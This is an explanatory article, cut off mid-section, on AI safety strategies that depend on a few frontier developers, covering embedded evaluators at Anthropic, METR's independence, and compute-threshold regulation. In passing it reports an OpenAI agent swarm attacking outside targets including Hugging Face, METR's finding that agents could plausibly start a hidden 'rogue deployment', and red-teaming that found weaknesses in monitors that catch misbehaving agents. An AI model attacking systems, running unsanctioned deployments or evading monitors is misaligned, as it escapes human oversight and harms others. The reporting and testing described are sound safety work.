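# AI safety strategies that bet on a few leading developers, and whether they concentrate power

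## What it means to bet on a few AI developers

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse or loss of control. Much of that effort assumes that a few companies, or one government project, will build the most advanced systems, and people in Washington are now arguing about what follows from that assumption. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked for a federal law on frontier developers, those that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says they should assess risks before training, undergo tests that could block a release, admit outside evaluators, and slow down. Critics see this as an attempt to lock in Anthropic's lead. A year earlier, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", had accused the company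 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected the day the essay appeared that rules made for companies with many lawyers let incumbents shut out newcomers, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. Not all the critics want less regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but says he supports only the kind of rule that gives Anthropic an advantage.

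A few-actor bet is a strategy that works mainly if a small number of developers control the most advanced AI. Someone can make this bet without wanting that outcome or thinking it the most likely one. For example, five safety inspectors, one in each of five companies, can monitor all frontier development if only those companies are doing it, but very little of it if anyone with a modest data centre can train a comparable model. Other safety work depends much less on the number of developers. Securing a hospital's computers helps whether attackers use one company's model or models built by a thousand different people.

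### The three forms

Some people work closely with the leading companies. Since the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic has worked with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who sit inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei had promised this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It is part of what he calls a race to the top, in which one company shows that careful practice and commercial success go together and the others copy it. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take far more interest in the practice. This works only if rivals compete for the same few recruits. Amodei concedes in the November essay that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

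Others want the state to decide who may build or release frontier models. Licensing requires official permission before an activity begins, and a compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. Amodei's November proposal comes close to a licence. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies, or testing organisations they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the government could block a commercial release or a company's internal use. This goes well beyond what Amodei used to ask for. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far kept to measures like transparency laws, chip export controls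 and data on AI's effects on jobs because nothing more seemed possible. A licensing office works best when it has few companies to watch because, as Amodei warns, a single defecting company is enough to put the public at risk.

In the remaining form, a government backs one developer. It may favour a national champion (a company that gets money, contracts or protection as the country's representative in the field) or run the work itself. The usual example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 set of essays. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, read him as proposing that the United States eventually forbid private companies to work on transformative AI (AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did) and pay for a government-run "AGI Manhattan Project" instead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual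 work as well as people can.

Winter and Bullock prefer a strategy that relies less on a single forecast. They want governments to build expertise, require reporting and protect whistleblowers now, and to decide later how strictly to regulate. Even this plan is slightly better suited to a small frontier, since most of the reports and whistleblowers would come from today's leading companies, but little would be lost if the frontier spread to more developers.

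### Leverage weighting

People bet on a few AI developers even when they are unsure that only a few will stay at the frontier. They do so because of leverage weighting, which means giving more weight to the scenarios where their effort would change the outcome most.

A hypothetical funder has ten million dollars to give away and thinks three futures are about equally likely. In the first, four companies build the most advanced AI, and a few dozen people, some of whom already talk to her, decide how they do it. In the second, a ministry runs a secret project, and she knows nobody there. In the third, thousands of groups around the world train powerful models or adapt other people's. She gives most of the money to work aimed at the first future, though she would split it evenly if she went by probability alone, because there it can pay for a research team whose results a few dozen people might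 act on. The same sum spread over thousands of groups would change almost nothing, and the ministry would not give her access. She would make the same choice if she thought the first future somewhat less likely than the others. How much less depends on the probability of each future multiplied by the effect her money would have in it.

The fullest recent statement of this reasoning is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), also published as *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* Forethought advises people choosing where to spend effort to consider both how probable a scenario is and its leverage, meaning how much impact a given strategy would have if that scenario came about. The note compares dates, not numbers of developers, but in its scenarios more developers might lead at later dates. Forethought thinks that if AI can do all of AI research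 by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be the first to reach that point. By 2035, it thinks, other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, and by 2045 China is as likely as the United States to be in front.

Forethought writes that the AI safety community is closely tied to today's leading projects, and that many of its members work at or with those companies. It expects the community to have less influence over a government-run project, and less still if China takes the lead. This argument generalizes the funder's reliance on its own contacts.

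Yet Forethought reaches a different conclusion about the funder than the simple story does. Assuming people keep control of AI in both cases, it estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if full automation comes around 2035 than if it comes by 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by more than about one and a half points in the 2027 world to justify working on the earlier date. Forethought finds that experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly do that, but funders probably cannot, because there is too little time to spend large sums well. It describes the work as rough and much of the arithmetic as guesswork, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. The distinction between people and money is more useful. How much someone can achieve depends on what they have to contribute,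 so a strategy that suits a well-connected researcher may not suit the foundation that pays her.

A future with a few leading developers is also easier to think about, as older writing in the same circles shows. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies how to reduce suffering, contrasts AI that acts as a single agent with AI spread through a system like the economy. In the spread-out case there is no single agent to control, and the change is gradual and hard to steer, as industrialisation was. (An agent is not the same as a company, but a similar difficulty applies when there are many companies.) The CLR author thought the spread-out case more likely, and became mildly sceptical of technical safety work as a result. The funder did the opposite from a similar starting point. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion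 site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, the person who asked *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff multipolar world* could list priorities for a future with one leader, but had "much less idea what to do" in one with many.

People's estimates of where they have leverage depend partly on where they already have a plan and friends, and neither determines where help would do the most good. Someone who spent five years getting to know community colleges or the governments of mid-sized countries would find leverage there too.

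This kind of leverage can also expire. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht traces the movement's best results to 2023, when advocates reached politicians who knew little about AI and admitted it. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, whose meetings with prominent safety advocates led to the UK's AI Safety Institute and an international summit. Politicians have since formed opinions about AI, and the experts now have reputations. In Leicht's view, the movement has little public support to fall back on because it chose to persuade elites. This is one observer's reading, but it fits the Forethought note's prediction that access shrinks over time.

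### What is concentrated, and what people claim about it

"Concentration" has at least four meanings in these arguments, and a company can have a lot of one kind and little of another.

Technical capability means the ability to train the best models. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a small group shares the lead and any company in it could fall behind. He has an interest in describing the race as close, since that makes his company's six-week delay of its next model look like a bigger sacrifice.

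Revenue can concentrate in a company with no technical lead, because customers tend to keep what they have already installed. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn in the future, so it is a weaker measure than market share.

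Computing hardware means the chips, the machines that make them and the data centres that hold them. A company may train an excellent model without owning any of this hardware. Control of it is divided between countries as much as between companies. Forethought assumes that the United States controls the supply chain for now, and Amodei wants to keep chips and chip-making equipment out of China so that American companies can develop AI more slowly.

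The last is control over decisions about how people use AI. A company can build one of the best models in the world and still lose this control if it releases the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. This is why open-weight models are so sharply disputed. Wilcox accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on them to protect its closed models. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, reported that Amodei replied to a similar charge in July by saying Anthropic had never called for a ban. Regulators can also gain control over these decisions. One with the power to block any frontier model would hold a great deal of control, even though the companies kept the revenue. Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would hold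 this power.

Power concentration, in the sense that worries most writers on the subject, means control over decisions, wealth or force held by a few people or bodies, with weak checks on them. No market measure captures all of this.

People also confuse three claims: that concentration is coming, that it would be good, and that one should plan for it. The first is a forecast, the second a value judgement and the third advice, and someone can accept one without accepting the others. Forethought expects a small frontier if AI advances quickly, and thinks this would be dangerous. In its 2027 scenario, extreme concentration of power is the main thing that lowers the value of the future. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, one of the note's authors put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at about 22 per cent if full automation comes by 2027, against 7 per cent if it comes by 2045.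 Forethought still advises some people to work on the 2027 case. Winter and Bullock cite the programmer Vitalik Buterin's "defensive acceleration", a proposal for avoiding a closed and centralised future. Buterin treats the forecast as a threat to work against.

Critics of Anthropic sometimes mistake planning for four leading companies for wanting only four. Its defenders make a different mistake when they treat evidence that few companies will lead, however strong, as showing that those companies' chief executives should help write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Donald Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply that regulation.

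### Timeline

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others start OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.
- 2023: An open letter calls for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. Amodei still thinks that the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of the day were too weak to learn much from. In November Sunak hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
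- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.
- September 2026: After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacks outside targets during a test, Amodei calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright.
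- October 2026: A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaks. It would override a good deal of state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges it not clearly better than passing nothing. Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, later calls it the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).
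- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress and will take control in January. Anthropic sells shares to the public. On the 30th Amodei publishes his five principles for a federal law and says that he will make passing them one of his top priorities; Bullock predicts that Anthropic will go on opposing strong bills.

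## The case for working closely with the leading companies

A safety method has no effect until someone who trains powerful models uses it. If a university group finds a way to catch models that behave well only when they recognise a test, it can publish the method, but a few research managers at the leading companies will decide whether to run it on next year's strongest model. People who want to work closely with those companies see this as an opportunity, since there are so few managers to persuade. Amodei makes a related point in his November essay when he argues that the risks of AI are not fixed. He writes that developers' safeguards determine whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon, and that the chance of people losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers hold it back when something looks wrong.

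Outsiders who work closely with the companies also learn things that they couldn't learn otherwise. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, pointed out that outsiders struggle to tell how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had some success at this before anyone promised to embed evaluators. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of the year. One non-profit could do this because it had only four companies to visit. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning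 a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

### The race to the top

Amodei's race to the top adds the claim that one company can change how its rivals behave without having any authority over them. The company first builds models good enough to attract researchers and customers. It then adopts a practice that its rivals lack and publishes its technical methods so that they can copy them cheaply. Recruits put pressure on the firms they turned down by telling them about the practice, and Amodei says that customers and journalists sometimes create the same pressure. The company also publishes detailed analyses of its models' risks, so that the public can judge the whole industry better. If all this works, the total risk from AI is lower than if Anthropic had never existed.

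Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, so the strategy works only if the practices that rivals copy remove more risk than the extra speed adds. Nobody has measured either amount. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports him, and writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. That would be evidence that the company is sincere, but not that others followed it. The recruiting story is better evidence, since he says rivals respond "almost without fail", but he is the only source for this. Mowshowitz offers another explanation for what candidates say. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to look like a good cultural fit and may praise the practice for that reason, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. Mowshowitz still thinks the effect is usually good.

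Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks this undermines the case for being in front at all, since Anthropic could raise its rivals' standards from second place. His deeper objection is that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". If so, companies that copied Anthropic would still have standards that are too low, and the competition would bring dangerous models sooner. Counting how many companies adopt a practice can't settle this, because the two disagree about how much care very capable systems need. Amodei believes that people can build them safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Amodei would notice if he were wrong.

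### Safety frameworks since 2023

The clearest case of copying began in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, published a description of responsible scaling policies, as its *Updates* page shows, and Anthropic adopted one the same month. A company with such a policy tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results set the model's risk level, and the company promises not to release the model until it has the safeguards for that level. Other leading companies then published their own versions, though no American law required it, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). By February 2025, METR's list of companies with safety policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*, a summary of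 METR's comparison of these policies, puts the number at twelve.

This is good evidence that engagement can spread a practice. A small outside group worked out the idea, one company took it up, and most of the industry had something similar within about two years. It is weaker evidence for the race to the top, because governments were also pushing for it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and nobody can say how many would have done so just because Anthropic had.

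A company can also rewrite its voluntary promises. Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more dangerous. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having fully kept that promise, Obsolete reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered tests for detecting when a model was getting close to those thresholds.

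Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version was a complete rewrite based on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

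A serious argument supports this condition. If a careful company stops while a rival one month behind carries on, the rival builds the dangerous model instead and the careful company loses its influence. But the condition also limits the pledge to times when pausing would do Anthropic little competitive harm. If the American frontier companies are as close together as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom have a lead that it would call significant. If others copy the policy, as they copied the 2023 one, the problem gets worse, because only the company in front would have to pause. Anthropic has gone beyond what the policy requires at least once, when it delayed its next model.

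A company's written policies can also stop matching what it does. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if it has to, submit one version for the law and keep another "for real". He values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, partly because they often contain things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that would be hard for a less willing company to game.

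### The September plan

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that setting a good example was enough. In his essay that month, he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with equally bad aims could take over much of the internet. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

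Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would permanently host embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, though some forms of agreement would need government help because of competition law. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's. He doesn't insist on this order, but it clearly makes sense to start with the evaluators, because a company that agrees to slow down wants to know that its rivals are slowing down too, and it can't check this from outside.

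Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, several of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The companies had followed Anthropic about as fast as a race to the top could go, though so far they had only made the same promise.

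Anthropic set out its part on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It says it will generally try to share those details when the need is great enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

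Agreeing on the right to publish was harder than agreeing on desks for the reviewers. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require METR to black out information in a few narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has talked to Hugging Face.

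These terms are much better than evaluators used to get. A few years earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with the companies as informal pilots, with no formal evaluator arrangement. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it supported outside assessors in publishing their work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Mowshowitz thought the September pledges were excellent, but he believes neither company is giving the full access that "employee-like" promised. He blames the cost and annoyance of protecting intellectual property more than bad faith.

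OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report also published by Formosa Deportiva. That month it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them, even if they have access to many systems. Some outside work at OpenAI still went ahead. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses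 to spot misbehaving agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Critics started to question METR's independence within days of Amodei's essay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. He credits METR with candour, but thinks many of its staff would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

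METR also has ties to the leading companies. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and it grew out of a centre run by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. Such ties are partly unavoidable, since few people learn to assess frontier models without having worked near one.

METR depends less on the companies for money. It is funded mainly by donations and says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had earlier written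 on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits and not from senior decision-makers. METR does accept large amounts of free computing from the companies, in the form of tokens for using their models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. METR comes close to meeting the financial standard, but it could hardly do its work if the companies withdrew their models.

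Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks that refusing company money misses the larger problem. He found the same names and funders recurring across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, including METR, that had published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the twelve, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds also support METR. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a foundation called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors.

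Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own standard to METR. METR asks its staff to list every possible conflict of interest and then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He expects that many would. METR replies on its website that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. This doesn't really answer him, because METR is describing individual assessments and he is criticizing how the whole field is funded. But his evidence consists of connections, and he doesn't cite a case where one of them changed a finding.

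Evaluators can also get money from the companies they assess. Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks those companies to pay a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. Auditors in other industries are also paid by the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to keep the client happy. METR doesn't have that reason, but it still needs companies to give it access.

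METR's publications about Anthropic are the best test of METR's independence so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's claim that its current models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. On 5 November METR published two more assessments, from work that began before the embedded team arrived. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic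 had said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report stated this less confidently, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

So METR disagreed with its host in public, on a question that mattered to investors, just before Anthropic sold its shares. An evaluator that simply served the company probably wouldn't have done this. But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admitted that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal (the passage also appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung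 der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable worry, and it will apply to almost any important finding about what drives AI progress. But as Anthropic blacks out more, readers have to trust METR more, so it matters more who METR's friends and funders are.

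### What evaluators can't do

None of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a company from doing anything. METR can publish that a company has crossed its own warning threshold, but the company decides what to do about it. Karpf thinks embedded evaluators will fail for this reason. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that force, he expects something more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also doubts that evaluators would stay in their jobs. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and thinks someone who does the same work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. Barnes has said that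 pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit, which supports Karpf's point, though METR's $71 million should help.

Amodei doesn't claim that self-regulation is enough either. His November proposals would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, so he and Karpf now agree that companies shouldn't be free to remove them. They still disagree about who should design the rules. Karpf doesn't want the industry to do it, and cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's argument that the commission could use its existing powers to be much tougher on AI companies.

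## The case for licences and compute thresholds

A legislature that wants to force AI companies to admit inspectors has to define which companies the law covers. It can't just name today's leaders, because the list will change. Since 2023, most lawmakers who have tried to write such a definition have used compute thresholds. A developer knows how much computation it used to train a model before releasing it, the amount rises roughly with the model's capabilities, and only well-funded companies can afford a lot of it.

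### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The requirement would apply to his own company as well as its rivals, and the agency could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards.

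Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought frontier models were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, users find ways around safeguards after release, and copies can spread quickly. A regulator who waits for harm may be too late. They recommended safety standards, registration so that officials know who is training what, and enforcement, which could come from an authority with the power to punish companies or from requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them.

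The paper's 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so people at companies that might have needed licences helped make the case for them. Being listed did not mean a contributor agreed with the whole paper. The group admitted that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law and suggested, as a first step, looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computation.

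### Why proponents count computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of regulating by training compute. By its figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The chip would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the 2023 American rules.

A company can estimate the total computation before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and it has to do so to budget for the run. A regulator can therefore demand tight security during training, when someone could already steal the model. Officials can also check the total with the company that rents out the chips, which can see how much computation its customer used without seeing the model or the data. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative about danger, but nobody can run them until there is a model to test.

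*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and others, argues more broadly that computing power is easier to govern than data or ideas because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Tens of thousands of chips take up buildings and draw a lot of electricity, and a government can stop someone from buying chips more easily than it can stop them from reading a paper.

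Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer errors when predicting text, and that models with fewer errors tend to be better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, or if people rely on them and they fail. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect and that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

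Supporters of a compute threshold want to use it only as a first filter. A developer that crosses the threshold would have to tell the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. European law already treats large online platforms in a similar way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates for society, whether or not anyone has shown that it causes harm.

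### The laws so far

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations | Notify the government, report how they protect the model's weights, share results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models; above 10^25 FLOP the law presumes systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | These duties began in August 2025 |
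| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that earn over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
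| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers of frontier models | Disclose safety practices | Passed in 2026 with Anthropic's support |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, so none is a licence of the kind Altman described. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, concludes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, draws on similar ideas. It counts the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents, a term Anthropic's own proposals define in much the same way.

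### What it costs to cross a threshold

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, less than half the top speed of Nvidia's H100, and costs $2 an hour to rent. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 69 million hours of chip time and cost about $140 million. A company with 25,000 of these chips would finish in just under four months. Performing 10^25 operations would take a tenth of the time and cost about $14 million.

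Heim and Koessler estimated half as much, $70 million and $7 million. They assumed a rent of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their total implies that the chips do useful work nearly twice as fast as I assumed in my example.

 Neither estimate includes salaries or the experiments that come before the final run.

At these prices, a well-funded start-up could cross the European threshold with one training run. A fixed threshold also gets cheaper to reach every year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so the price of a given run falls by about 28 per cent a year. The $140 million run would cost about $100 million after one year, $72 million after two and $37 million after four. A company that can spend $40 million on a training run falls well short of a 10^26 threshold today but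 could reach it in four years, even if its budget never grows.

Training budgets are growing too. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would cross each compute threshold by projecting the total computation available for AI. They assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release, divided among large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning expected each year to add more models than the last, with 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

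The forecast counts models, and one company can release several a year, so 81 models might come from only a dozen developers. It also includes models that their makers never offer in Europe or the United States. But it leaves out many smaller models, as well as companies that modify someone else's model and might take on duties as a result. A regulator planning its staff for 2028 would still be unwise to assume only a handful of cases.

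Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. In their median forecasts, it covers a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That suits a regulator with a fixed staff and keeps the law focused on the leading developers. But if a model trained in 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon, a model trained with the same computation in 2029 probably could too, and by then the moving threshold may no longer cover it. The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a certain level of ability. Many of the worst cases, including weapons, are of the second kind.

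### Three ways around the number

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Sara Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells AI models. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere draws on her essay to ask policymakers for thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and additional criteria. Cohere has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Hooker also contributed to the 2023 paper that proposed computation as a starting point.

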